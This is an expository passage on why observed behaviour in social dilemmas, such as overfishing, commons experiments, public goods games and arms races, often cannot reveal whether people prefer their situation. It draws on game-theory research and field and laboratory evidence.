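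Current algorithms still can't detect the external term. In *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026) score a candidate set of payoffs by adding up what each player could have gained by changing their own action while the others' actions stayed the same. Each gain is a difference between two payoffs with the same external term, so the term cancels. The authors designed the method to handle noisy observations, and it does this better than an older approach in a simulated economy of 20 firms selling in seven markets. They point out that a model can predict behaviour perfectly and still have the wrong parameters.

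The missing external term does little harm in their simulated economy, because a firm in the model that produces nothing earns nothing, whatever its rivals do. This assumption fixes the external term before any data are observed. It is reasonable for a firm's profits, but much less reasonable for a fisher who stays ashore for a night and still depends on the lake for a living.

### Paying people to change what they do

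An experimenter can learn more than an observer by changing the incentives. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues study a principal, an outside party who initially knows nothing about the players' preferences but can pay them for particular actions.

On the lake, a principal can offer a fisher a small payment for fishing lightly, raise it each night and see that the fisher switches at 3. This is harder with players who are still learning, because they respond to past payments as well as present ones. Zhang and colleagues get round this by setting up a contest in which the player tries to maximise the sum of utility and payment while the principal tries to minimise it. The contest settles when the payments cancel out the player's own preferences, so the principal can work out the preferences from the payments. For a fisher, that means paying 3 more for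 light fishing than for heavy.

The method works for any players who learn well enough that, in the long run, they do no worse than if they had stuck to their best single action. The number of rounds it needs grows only polynomially with the number of possible outcomes, which for ten boats is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But it recovers each player's utility only up to a term that depends on the others' actions. The payments depend on what the fisher does, so they measure how much the fisher values doing it, and they would stop at 3 on the twin as well.

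Zhang and colleagues consider this enough for most practical purposes, and it is enough for predicting or influencing behaviour. Their principal can even steer the players towards an outcome of its choice without knowing their utilities in advance. That makes the gap more serious, because the principal can bring about a change without knowing whether the players want it. If it offered each fisher slightly more than 3 to fish lightly, it would get ten light boats on either lake. Leaving the payments aside, each fisher's payoff would rise from 4 to 10 on the lake and fall from 13 to 10 on the twin. To find out whether the fishers wanted the change, the principal would need to ask about all ten boats at once, for instance through a vote or a joint offer.

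### Mosquito nets

Economists have run into the same limit when evaluating real policies. Bhattacharya, Dupas and Kanaya (2022), in *Demand and Welfare Analysis in Discrete Choice Models with Social Interactions*, ask who would gain from a subsidy for insecticide-treated mosquito nets in rural Kenya. They use data from an experiment in eleven villages that offered households nets at randomly varied prices. Households were more willing to buy a net when they expected more of their neighbours to buy one.

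This could happen because people like to conform, or because they learn from each other that nets work. But it could also happen because they think a neighbour's net drives mosquitoes towards homes without one. (The medical evidence suggests that other people's nets protect you, but choices depend on what people believe.) In the model, a household's utility includes a₁π if it buys a net and a₀π if it doesn't, where π is the share of the village it expects to buy one. Its choice depends only on the difference, a₁ − a₀.

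Suppose that this difference is 2 and that a subsidy for poor households raises the share of buyers from 30% to 60%. Consider a household too well off to qualify:

| Source of the influence | Effect if it buys a net | Effect if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' nets make owning one more valuable (a₁ = 2, a₀ = 0) | +0.6 | 0 |
| Neighbours' nets make having none more dangerous (a₁ = 0, a₀ = −2) | 0 | −0.6 |

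With these invented numbers, both versions predict the same sales of nets at every price. Choice data are therefore enough to forecast demand, but not to work out whether the subsidy helps or harms the people who don't receive it.

When neighbours don't influence each other, economists avoid this problem by setting the value of not buying to zero, which is harmless as long as that value is fixed. Here it changes whenever the neighbours' choices change. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that measuring welfare requires learning about each kind of influence separately, possibly by surveying people about why they act as they do.

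In a 2019 version of the paper, Bhattacharya and colleagues still put bounds on the answer by assuming that neighbours' nets never make a buyer worse off and never make a non-buyer better off. For households that don't qualify for the subsidy, the resulting range includes both gains and losses. The assumption is sensible for nets but would be wrong on the lake. There, the other boats lower a fisher's payoff by the same amount whether that fisher fishes heavily or lightly, so a₁ and a₀ are both −9 and the choice data would show no social influence. Under the assumption, a₁ can't be negative and a₀ can't be positive, so if they are equal, both must be zero. The analyst would therefore mistake the lake for its twin, where the other boats have no effect on a fisher's payoff.

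The choice of formula can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Volpe (2026), in *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions*, studies how schoolchildren influence each other, including in whether they take deworming treatment. Volpe's formula gives people a bonus for an action that grows with the share of others they expect to take it. Another common formula penalizes people for differing from the average. Volpe notes that it leads to the same choices, so someone who cared only about predicting choices could use either formula. But the two can imply different welfare. If the strength of the influence is 2 and we match the formulas so that choices agree, the penalty version gives each person 1 unit less welfare than the bonus version when everyone else takes the action.

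### Outcomes that nobody has tried

So far the observer has known how much each fisher gains from heavy fishing in every situation. A record of a single equilibrium doesn't provide even that. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the feasible reward set, which contains every set of rewards under which the observed behaviour would be an equilibrium. Their running example is the Stag Hunt, in which each hunter's payoffs are:

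| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting stag | A | C |
| Hunting hare | B | D |

If both hunters always hunt stag, the observer learns only that A is at least as large as B. C and D could be anything. Freihaut and Ramponi give two examples of feasible rewards. In one, each player loses 10 if both hunt hare. In the other, hunting stag is the best choice whatever the partner does, so the game is no longer a Stag Hunt.

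If both hunters always hunt hare, the observer learns only that D is at least as large as C. It learns nothing about A, the payoff from hunting stag together, which determines whether they are trapped.

This is a different problem from the external term, and some noise in people's behaviour can solve it. Freihaut and Ramponi use entropy regularization, which gives players a bonus for randomness. They then choose better actions more often but try everything sometimes, much as Alice did in the vase tests. In the example, A is 3, D is 1, and B and C are 0. One player hunts stag 78% of the time and the other 89%, and the observer knows how noisy each of them is. A player's frequency depends on the average gain from hunting stag, weighted by what the partner does, so the observer gets one equation from each player:

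0.89(A − B) − 0.11(D − C) = 2.58

0.78(A − B) − 0.22(D − C) = 2.14

Solving these gives A − B ≈ 3 and D − C ≈ 1, which rules out the strange rewards above. This works only because the game is symmetric and one player is noisier than the other. If the players were equally noisy, the two equations would be the same.

The observer now knows the hunters' incentives even in situations that rarely arise. But to tell whether they would rather both hunt stag or both hunt hare, it needs A − D, and the equations don't contain it. Add 5 to a hunter's payoff whenever the *partner* hunts hare:

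| | A | B | C | D | A − B | D − C | Better for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Hunting stag |
| With 5 added | 3 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Hunting hare |

Both games produce the same frequencies of 78% and 89%. Entropy regularization therefore helps with unplayed outcomes and does nothing about the external term.

Freihaut and Ramponi find one case in which behaviour determines the rewards up to a harmless constant. Each player's reward must be the sum of a part that depends on their own action and a part that depends on the other's, and the game must be zero-sum, so that one player's gain is always the other's loss. The lake meets the first condition, so that condition isn't enough by itself. The zero-sum condition lets the observer infer the second part of each player's reward from the other player's choices.

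An inference from behaviour about which outcome people want is only as good as its assumption about how their interests are related. Suppose two boats each gain 3 from their own heavy fishing, and let h₁ and h₂ equal 1 for a boat that fishes heavily and 0 for one that fishes lightly. If their interests are directly opposed, the first boat earns 3h₁ − 3h₂, and both fishing heavily is worth 0 to each, the same as both fishing lightly. If their interests are identical, each earns 3h₁ + 3h₂, and both fishing heavily is worth 6 to each. Both boats fish heavily in either case, so their behaviour doesn't show whether they prefer that outcome to both fishing lightly.

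### When restraint hides a preference

Behaviour can also mislead when people like the outcome. Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, used the Prisoner's Dilemma to criticize revealed preference, the economic practice of inferring people's preferences from their choices. Two prisoners who both follow a code of never confessing end up better off, by their own standards, than two who each pursue their own interest. But an observer who inferred their preferences from their refusal to confess would get those preferences wrong.

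Suppose that all ten crews on the lake fish lightly because custom requires it. An observer who reads each crew's choice as a preference will conclude that a crew gains nothing from fishing heavily, when it would gain 3. The cruder inference that people like the state they are in would be correct here. But the observer would be wrong about what each crew would do if the custom weakened, which matters a great deal to anyone thinking of changing it.

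Some game theorists avoid Sen's objection by defining payoffs as whatever the players' choices reveal. If a fisher chooses light fishing, light fishing has the higher payoff by definition. This is consistent, but we can't use it to tell the lake from its twin. No fisher ever chooses between all ten boats fishing heavily and all ten fishing lightly, so under this definition the fishers' choices don't establish a preference between those outcomes.

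The observer also may not know how rational people are. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward, given a suitable account of how the person plans. Someone who hated heavy fishing but always picked their worst option would fish heavily too. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule this out, because reversing both the reward and the planning gives an explanation about as simple as the original. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about human rationality that it can't learn from behaviour. Such assumptions would determine the sign of the 3 but not c, because the lake and the twin are indistinguishable even when the observer knows that every fisher is perfectly rational.

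### Choices that do carry information

Strategic equivalence holds for a fixed set of options. It fails when people can choose how exposed they are to other people's behaviour, because the external term then affects their own decisions.

The simplest such choice is leaving. Suppose each of the ten fishers can take a job on land worth 7.5. On the lake, a fisher surrounded by nine heavy boats earns only 4, so fishers start to leave. They stop when six boats remain, since each of the six earns 13 − 5 = 8, while a seventh boat would bring everyone down to 7. On the twin, where everyone earns 13, nobody leaves. The observer can tell the lakes apart if it knows what the job is worth and that this value doesn't depend on the boats. But the test only works if people have better work to leave for. Most of the Uvira fishermen said they fish for lack of more profitable work, so their staying on the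 water reveals little.

Moving to a less crowded place is even more useful, because it can put a price on the difference. A heavy fisher earns 4 on a lake with nine other heavy boats and 9 on a lake with four, so the fisher would pay up to 5 more for a berth on the second lake, or 1 for each heavy boat avoided. On the twin, where the boats do no harm, a fisher would pay nothing extra.

House prices can also show how much people value clean air. One household's car and chimney hardly affect the air it breathes, so how much it pollutes reveals almost nothing about how much it values clean air. Where it chooses to live can reveal a lot, but dirty places differ from clean ones in other ways, such as having more jobs. So simple comparisons of house prices give unstable results, and some even suggest that people pay extra for dirty air.

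In *Does Air Quality Matter?* (2005), the economists Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone used counties' regulatory status under the US Clean Air Act in the mid-1970s to isolate changes in pollution that came from the law and not from the local economy. Counties where particulate pollution exceeded a federal ceiling faced much stricter rules on polluters than counties below it. Chay and Greenstone estimated that a 1% fall in particulates raised house values by 0.20% to 0.35%. Over the 1970s, the improvement in air quality that the rules brought about was associated with a $45 billion rise in total housing value in the regulated counties.

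This is evidence about the external term, from behaviour alone. To read it as what people would pay for cleaner air, we have to assume that:

- buyers notice the air quality, or at least its effects;
- they can afford to move and are free to do so;
- the rules didn't change house prices in some other way, for example by closing factories and lowering local wages;
- the people whose bids set the price value clean air about as much as everyone else.

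The last assumption is the weakest, since people who care most about clean air tend to move to places that have it. Prices also reflect ability to pay, so the preferences of poorer households count for less.

Even a perfect estimate would show only how much people value others polluting less, not whether they would give up what they gain from polluting to get it. On the lake, the observer could infer from payments that a fisher gains 3 from heavy fishing, and from berth prices that each other heavy boat reduces the fisher's benefit by 1. If all ten switched to light fishing, each fisher would give up 3 and gain 9. This reasoning assumes that the ninth heavy boat does as much harm as the first, which small differences in exposure can't establish. It also requires places with different levels of exposure, so it can't be applied to an arms race, where no state can move to a world without one.

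### What repetition adds

Repeated interaction can bring the external term into people's decisions even when they can't move. What a fisher does on a single night doesn't affect what the others do that night, but over many seasons it can, because the others may respond next year to what the fisher does this year. The harm from their boats then depends on the fisher's own choices, so two games that are strategically equivalent when played once may not be when repeated.

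Dasdan's condition for a threat to hold shows how much an observer could learn. If the fishers keep fishing lightly only because a breach would send everyone back to heavy fishing for good, then rearranging the condition gives

v ≥ (1 − δ)G ÷ (δψ),

where v is what each fisher would lose per season if cooperation collapsed. Suppose that a cheat gains G = 3, that the others always catch cheats (ψ = 1) and that a fisher gives next season half the weight of this one (δ = 0.5). Then v must be at least 3. An observer who sees restraint last under these conditions can infer that each fisher would rather have ten light boats than ten heavy ones, by at least 3 a season. On the twin, v is −3. A threat to return to heavy fishing would be a promise of something better, and it could not hold anyone back.

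The observer has to know that the threat sustains the restraint. A patrol boat that fined heavy fishers, or a custom of the kind Sen described, could produce the same light fishing on the twin. The bound also weakens as the fishers become more patient. With δ = 0.9, it falls from 3 to 0.33, because people who care a lot about the future will hold back even to avoid a small loss.

Repetition alone isn't enough either. The players that Zhang and colleagues study may play for thousands of rounds without revealing the external term. The players' learning rule compares what each action earned with what another action would have earned *given what the others did* in that round. It doesn't account for the fact that the others might have acted differently in response.

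Finally, everyone fishing heavily every season remains an equilibrium of the repeated game on both lakes, so repetition doesn't help an observer who sees only heavy fishing. The observer would learn more from a single season when the crews tried to hold back, or when some accepted a loss to punish those who didn't.

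## Evidence from overused commons

In a laboratory, researchers can come close to checking an inference about preferences against what people actually want, which nobody can do for the fishers on a real lake. They pay participants by a formula they wrote themselves, so they know what every outcome is worth to each person, including the external term and the outcomes the group never reaches. They can then compare what the group does with what would pay its members best. The comparison is imperfect because participants also care about fairness and each other, but it is much better than anything available for Lake Tanganyika.

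### Eight people and a shared pool

In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Gardner used experiments to test whether people can keep an agreement about a shared resource when no outside authority enforces it. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, summarizes the design and results in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002).

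Each of eight participants gets 10 or 25 tokens a round. They can put each token into a safe investment with a fixed return or into a shared pool, where the return per token falls as the group invests more. The group gains most from the pool when it invests 36 tokens in total. In the Nash equilibrium, each person invests 8 tokens, for a total of 64, and the pool yields only 39% of the maximum.

From those figures, someone who puts x tokens in the pool gains x(72 − X) compared with the safe investment, apart from a constant factor, where X is the group's total. At the equilibrium, each participant puts in 8 tokens and gains 8 × 8 = 64. A participant who alone cuts back to 7 gains 7 × 9 = 63. If all eight cut back to an average of 4.5, the average gain is 4.5 × 36 = 162.

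When participants couldn't talk, groups whose members had 10 tokens each earned 34% of the maximum, and groups whose members had 25 each earned 21%. An observer who watched only the pool would see people overuse it round after round and might conclude that they didn't mind the overuse.

A more careful observer who modeled the eight as separate, self-interested people could also go wrong. If every round were alike, a yield of 21% would mean about 68 tokens in the pool. At that level, each participant would earn more by cutting back even if nobody else did, so the observer would have to conclude that they liked investing in the pool. Ostrom adds that hardly anyone followed the equilibrium strategy, even in groups whose average matched it.

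The researchers then left the payoffs from the pool alone and changed what participants could do about each other. These are the results for groups with 25 tokens each:

| What participants could do | Share of the maximum earned | Share left after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Fine each other, without talking | 37% | 9% |
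| Talk once, with fines imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then vote to adopt fines | 93% | 90% |

When participants had 10 tokens each, talking before every round raised their earnings from 34% to 99% of the maximum. The experimenters did not enforce any promises and individual decisions stayed anonymous, so standard game theory predicts that talking would change nothing.

Participants used the time to work out the best total, agree on shares and scold the group when the total came out too high. Knowing the best total wasn't enough by itself. In an experiment by Moir that Ostrom cites, the experimenter told participants the best joint strategy, and this affected their choices for only one round.

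The last row of the table covers only groups that voted for fines, which may have been more cooperative to begin with. But the pool paid the same in every row, so the overuse in the first row was poor evidence that participants liked it.

### Paying to punish strangers

In a public goods game, people give too little to something shared, whereas in an overused commons they take too much from it. In the version that Fehr and Gächter (1999) used in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, four people get 20 tokens each and can put any number into a project that pays every member 0.4 tokens for each token invested. A contributor therefore loses 0.6 tokens on each token invested, while the group gains 0.6 overall. Everyone ends up with 20 tokens if nobody contributes and 32 if everyone contributes everything.

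The participants played ten rounds of this game and another ten in which they could also punish one another. After seeing what the others had contributed, they could assign points that each cut the target's earnings for the round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, five cost 9 and ten cost 30.

Without punishment, between 53% and 75% of participants gave nothing in the final round, and the rest gave little. Someone who saw only the project's funding would conclude that people had tried the project and lost interest. With punishment, average contributions stayed between 50% and 95% of the endowment, depending on how the researchers formed the groups. In groups that stayed together, 82.5% of participants gave everything in the final round.

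Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) explain the decline in contributions better in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*. Many people are willing to contribute if others do, but want to give somewhat less than the others. Suppose everyone starts at 10 tokens and then gives 90% of what the others gave in the round before. By the tenth round they are giving 3.9, although nobody's preferences have changed.

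In some of Fehr and Gächter's sessions, a computer reshuffled the groups every round, so punishers had almost no chance of benefiting if their target behaved better later. They punished anyway, and more heavily the further someone's contribution fell below the group's standard. Their own low contributions had hidden how much they objected to low contributions from others. We can't use the amount they paid to measure the harm, though, because free riding also made contributors angry, and a person can pay to hurt someone they resent without having thought about which outcome would be best for the group.

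### Choosing a group with sanctions

Fehr and Gächter decided whether their participants could punish each other. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) reports an experiment, first published in 2006 with Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, in which participants chose for themselves. At the start of each of 30 rounds, 84 people each picked one of two groups. Both groups played a public goods game, but only one allowed members to reward and fine each other afterwards.

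| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the group with sanctions | 36.9% | 92.9% |
| Average contribution there, out of 20 | 12.7 | 19.4 |
| Average contribution in the group without sanctions | 7.3 | 0 |

An observer who looked only at the first round would conclude that most people didn't want sanctions. People had a reason to avoid the sanctioning group, since fines left its members with average earnings of 38.1, compared with 44.4 in the other group. But from the fifth round onwards, high contributors in the sanctioning group earned more than free riders in the other group.

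About 27% of those who moved into the sanctioning group went from giving nothing to giving everything between one round and the next. Their preferences probably did not change that quickly. An observer who had inferred from their earlier behaviour that they valued the project little would have had to reverse that estimate one round later.

Choosing a group resembles moving to a less crowded lake, because people compare life under each set of rules instead of responding to what others are doing. They could make this comparison only because a minority, at least 13% of all participants, made the sanctioning group worth joining by contributing a lot and punishing others in the first round, at some cost to themselves. If nobody had done that, there would have been no successful group to move to, and staying put would have revealed little about people's preferences.

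Some of the early reluctance also came from a forecasting error. In a follow-up with punishment but no rewards, Gürerk showed participants how the game had gone for earlier players. These informed participants were more willing to join the sanctioning group from the start and reached full cooperation sooner. This is a good reason to define an endorsed state as one people would keep if they were informed.

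### Voting for people who come later

In the experiments described so far, everyone would have earned more if everyone had taken less. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) removed that incentive. Five people share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. After each group, there is an 80% chance that another group of five follows. If a group takes no more than 50 units in total, the pool refills for the next one. If it takes more, every later group gets nothing. The present group therefore earns the most by emptying the pool.

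When people chose individually, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10. Yet of the 18 pools whose game continued to a second group, only 4 had refilled, and none lasted to the fourth group. If four people take 10 each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60 and the pool does not refill. An observer who saw only the pools would conclude that people care nothing for their successors, and would be wrong about two thirds of them.

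In another 20 games, each person voted for an amount and everyone received the median vote. All 20 pools survived. The proportion choosing 10 or less also rose from 68% to 88%, perhaps because nobody had to fear being the only one to hold back.

A rough calculation separates the two effects. Suppose people choose independently and a single large taker ruins the pool. If 68% of people are restrained, all five members are restrained in only 15% of groups, but at least three are restrained in 81%. The voting rule would therefore save most pools even if it changed nobody's mind. If 88% are restrained, a majority vote would save about 99% of pools. In later work on this kind of game, Hauser and co-authors found that voting had an effect beyond both its mechanical advantage and any change in what people expected of others.

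Far fewer pools survived when the vote bound only three of the five participants and the other two took what they liked. In simulations that resampled participants' actual decisions, 1.5% of pools lasted 15 generations when the vote bound three participants, against 84% when it bound all five.

Some participants wanted the money and the vote stopped them from taking it, so the emptied pool was not a trap for everybody. Moving from an emptied pool to a preserved one is not a Pareto improvement either, since the present group gives up half of what it could have had. The vote revealed that most people valued their successors enough to accept that loss, but their willingness had limits. Each time the researchers lowered the sustainable total by 10 units, so that restraint meant giving up more, the chance of saving the pool fell by about 15 percentage points.

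### Hardin's herders and Ostrom's irrigators

Hardin's essay suggested that ruin was inevitable, so any rescue had to come from outside. Ostrom disputed this in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009). She pointed out that the users of a pasture are free to talk to each other, unlike the prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma, whom the police deliberately keep apart. Researchers have to find out case by case whether the users can change their situation.

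Her colleagues compared published case studies, including those of 44 groups of inshore fishers. Eleven groups had no organization, and the other 33 had informal rules about who could fish in a place and how. A study of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal found that, after allowing for differences in terrain and size, farmer-run systems delivered more water to the far end of the canals, grew more food and stayed in better repair than government-run ones. Many of the farmers' dams were made of mud, trees and stones.

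Ostrom and her colleagues found no real group that used the threat from the repeated lake game, a permanent return to heavy fishing after a single breach. An observer who assumed this threat when calculating how much people value restraint would therefore usually be modeling an arrangement that doesn't exist.

No particular rule distinguished the commons that had lasted from those that had failed. Ostrom instead found eight broader regularities, which she called design principles. The examples here apply them to the lake:

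| Principle | What it could look like on the lake |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows which boats may fish and which waters the rules cover |
| Rules that fit local conditions and share costs in proportion to benefits | Closures match the breeding season, and crews with bigger catches do more patrolling |
| Collective choice | Most crews can take part in changing the rules |
| Monitoring | Crews, or people who answer to them, keep watch on the boats and the fish |
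| Graduated sanctions | A first breach brings a small fine, and repeated breaches bring larger ones |
| Conflict resolution | Crews can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and nearby |
| The right to organize | The government accepts the crews' right to make rules |
| Nested layers | Local groups belong to larger bodies that manage the whole lake |

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás reviewed more than 100 studies that tested these principles. According to Ostrom, two thirds of the studies confirmed that lasting systems have most of the principles and failed ones don't. Forest research also suggests that monitoring matters. Among 178 groups of forest users, those that monitored more tended to have denser forest, while a comparison of 163 forests found no difference in density between those in legally protected areas and the rest. These are correlations, and people may guard a forest more closely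 because it is in good condition.

The principles predict whether an arrangement will last, not whether people want it. Collective choice is the principle most directly relevant to whether people want it, because users who can change a rule but keep it have at least had the chance to reject it.

A commons without rules is harder to interpret. Ostrom compares what each user expects to gain from new rules with the costs of negotiating, adjusting to and monitoring them. On the lake, each fisher would gain 6 more per season if everyone fished lightly. If the meetings, new gear and patrols would cost each of them 7, nobody will organize. Heavy fishing is then not a trapped equilibrium, because the only attainable alternative is worse. If the costs came to 2, the fishers could still fail to organize because they distrust each other or because officials would overrule them, and heavy fishing on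 the same unregulated lake would then be a trapped equilibrium.

### Two signs of a trap

People in a trap often do two things that people who like their situation have little reason to do. They try to restrain others at their own cost, and they support rules that would bind themselves as well. The lake game shows why an observer should look for both. Let c again be the harm that each heavy boat does to every other fisher, and suppose that all ten are fishing heavily:

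| Harm c | A fisher's gain if a rule binds only the other nine | A fisher's gain if a rule binds all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the twin) | 0 | −3 |
| 0.2 | +1.8 | −1.2 |
| 1 (the lake) | +9 | +6 |

On the lake in the middle row, each fisher would pay up to 1.8 to restrain the others, yet all ten are better off when everyone fishes heavily than when everyone fishes lightly. Attempts to restrain others therefore show only that their behaviour harms the person trying to restrain them. Support for a rule that also binds the supporter indicates that this harm outweighs the supporter's gain from doing the same thing.

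Many Uvira fishermen asked for enforcement that would mostly restrain other people, and they tended to oppose a seasonal closure that would have restrained them too. By this test, they fit the middle row better than the bottom one, unless they have misjudged what a closure would do.

Smaller acts of self-restraint can also be evidence of people's preferences. Ostrom describes an experiment by Fehr and Leibbrandt with fishers on an open-access lake in northeastern Brazil. Those who contributed more in a public goods game also used nets with larger holes, which let young fish escape. An observer could identify people who were already giving up fish to preserve the stock by looking at their nets, but not from the total catch alone.

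People may break a rule even when they support its goal. In Colombia, Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis ran a forest-harvesting game with villagers who depend on local forests. In five communities, villagers could talk to each other but had no rule. In five others, the experimenters announced a rule that limited harvesting to the best level for the group, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round. The villagers under the rule harvested more than those who could talk. Inferring from their breaches that they wanted heavy harvesting would be a mistake, because they might have kept to the same limit if they had agreed on it themselves.

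### When the signs mislead

People sometimes punish those who cooperate. In the shared-pool experiments, a few fines on participants who had taken little from the pool appear to have been revenge by people who had been fined themselves. An observer who counted every fine as a demand for restraint would misread these, so the observer needs to know who paid to punish whom, and for what. In later work on institutions that participants chose themselves, Fehr and a co-author found that punishment of cooperators almost disappeared when judges decided the sanctions.

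Some users also benefit from open access. Ostrom gives the example of industrial fishing companies, which can fish elsewhere once a fishery declines, while local fishers need it to last. If such a company opposes limits, its opposition may accurately reflect its interests. A large majority of users could show both signs of a trap while the minority that does most of the fishing shows neither. The state would then be contested.

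A healthy commons can also mislead an observer. Suppose six crews force the other four off the lake and then agree to fish lightly. The six now earn 10 each instead of 4, the fish recover, and every remaining crew supports a rule that binds it. The four expelled crews have lost their living and no longer appear in the data. Ostrom's theory allows for this, because new rules need support only from those with the power to make them, and those who gain can impose losses on everyone else. An observer has to find out who used the resource before the rules existed and who could help make them.

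The cost of enforcement is a clue to how willing the remaining users are. Ostrom expects it to be much higher when many users don't think they benefit from the rules. In her experiments, fees and fines used up 18% of the maximum earnings when the experimenters imposed the system, and 3% when participants had voted for it. A lake that stays healthy only under constant patrols may therefore have many unwilling users. But patrols can also be there to keep outsiders away, and a thoroughly intimidated group may need very few patrols.

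## Evidence from arms races and status competition

A warship or a reputation for working late is worth much less when everyone else has one, unlike a fish, which is worth eating however many the neighbours catch. Much of what each side cares about in such contests is what others do, and the size of an arsenal or the length of a working day reveals very little about this part of their preferences.

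### Three rankings behind one stockpile

Suppose two rival states each choose whether to arm or hold back, and both arm. At least three sets of preferences would produce this result. Each state may want superiority so much that it prefers a race to a world where neither is armed. Each may prefer mutual restraint to a race, but cheat if it could, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Or each may like mutual restraint best and arm only because it doubts the other, as in the Stag Hunt. Here are invented payoffs for a state of each kind, facing a rival of the same kind:

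| This state | Its rival | Wants superiority | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Arms | Holds back | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Arms | Arms | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Holds back | Arms | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma column is the superiority column with 2 added whenever the rival holds back. This external term depends only on the rival's choice, so the two games are strategically equivalent. In both, a state gains 2 by arming whatever its rival does, so no record of weapons purchases could show which game the states are playing. But disarming together would benefit both states in the Prisoner's Dilemma and hurt both if they want superiority.

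A Stag Hunt state, by contrast, loses 2 by arming against a rival that holds back. But with these numbers, it holds back only if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Below that, it buys the same weapons as the others.

Negotiations can reveal more than stockpiles:

| | Offered a ban on both sides that neither could break | Certain that the rival has disarmed for good | What would make a treaty last |
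|---|---|---|---|
| Wants superiority | Refuses, or asks for terms that give it a lead | Keeps arming | Nothing, if the terms are equal |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Accepts | Keeps arming | Inspections, with a penalty for cheating |
| Stag Hunt | Accepts | Disarms | Enough inspection to reassure both sides |

Dasdan's condition for a lasting threat, applied earlier to light fishing on the lake, can also be used to work out how much inspection a treaty needs. Suppose both sides return to arming for good once inspectors detect a breach. A Prisoner's Dilemma state gains 2 in the year it cheats and loses 1 in each year after the treaty collapses. If inspectors catch every breach, the state complies as long as it gives next year at least two thirds of the weight it gives this year. If they catch half of all breaches, it must give next year at least four fifths of the weight. A state that wants superiority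 would welcome the treaty's collapse, so no amount of inspection would make it comply. A Stag Hunt state gains nothing from cheating and needs inspectors only to tell it whether the other side is complying.

If a state refuses equal limits even with good inspection, that is therefore fairly strong evidence that it wants superiority. Objecting to one inspection clause is much weaker evidence, because inspectors can also learn things that would help a rival in a war.

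### Why a contented state may look aggressive

Jervis describes a security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British objected that it could only be meant for attack. Jervis calls their position half correct, since the German fleet was aimed at Britain, but the British often overlooked how their own fleet appeared to Germany.

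Even conquest is uncertain evidence of ambition. A state that would be content with its borders may seize land to secure supplies or keep rivals at a distance, and then need more land to protect what it has taken. Jervis quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour complaining that about every five years he found a new area Britain had to guard, supposedly to protect the gateways of India.

States also differ in how badly they would suffer from trusting the wrong rival. Suppose that holding back while the rival arms is worth −8 to a Stag Hunt state instead of 0. The state then has to be about 83% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same, up from 50%, although it likes mutual restraint as much as before. Jervis illustrates this difference with Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island and could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria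 had strong neighbours and couldn't wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in the affairs of smaller states. An observer might mistake this effect of geography for greater ambition on Austria's part.

A state may arm even against a neighbour it trusts today because, as Jervis points out, leaders can't bind their successors.

### How each side saw the other

One way to find out how states rank these outcomes is to ask the people who run them. The psychologist Scott Plous tried this for the nuclear arms race in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), using survey data from the US Senate and from "surrogate" Soviet political elites, who stood in for the Soviet leadership. He also reviewed both countries' political declarations.

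Plous concluded that the arms race may have been a "perceptual dilemma", in which the two sides disagree about the payoffs and both are wrong, rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. His data were consistent with both countries liking mutual disarmament best, but each thinking that the other most wanted to be the only one armed.

In terms of the payoffs above, each side is a Stag Hunt state that mistakes its rival for one of the other two kinds. It expects the rival to arm no matter what, so it arms too. The rival sees this and becomes more confident in its own mistaken belief. From outside, the race looks just like a Prisoner's Dilemma. But in a Prisoner's Dilemma both sides would cheat, so they need enforcement, whereas here one side might correct the mistake by holding back first.

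Plous (1987) tested that idea with an experiment in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*. He compared a strategy that matched the other player's moves with one that cooperated unconditionally for a while before matching. The opening concessions raised cooperation more in a perceptual dilemma than in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

A rough calculation shows why a concession can be worth the risk. In the Stag Hunt, a state that holds back alone for a year gets 0 instead of 2. If its rival then follows, it gets 5 a year instead of 2, a gain of 30 over ten further years, weighted equally. The concession is therefore worthwhile if the rival is more than about 7% likely to follow. For the vulnerable state that gets −8 when it holds back alone, the threshold is 33%.

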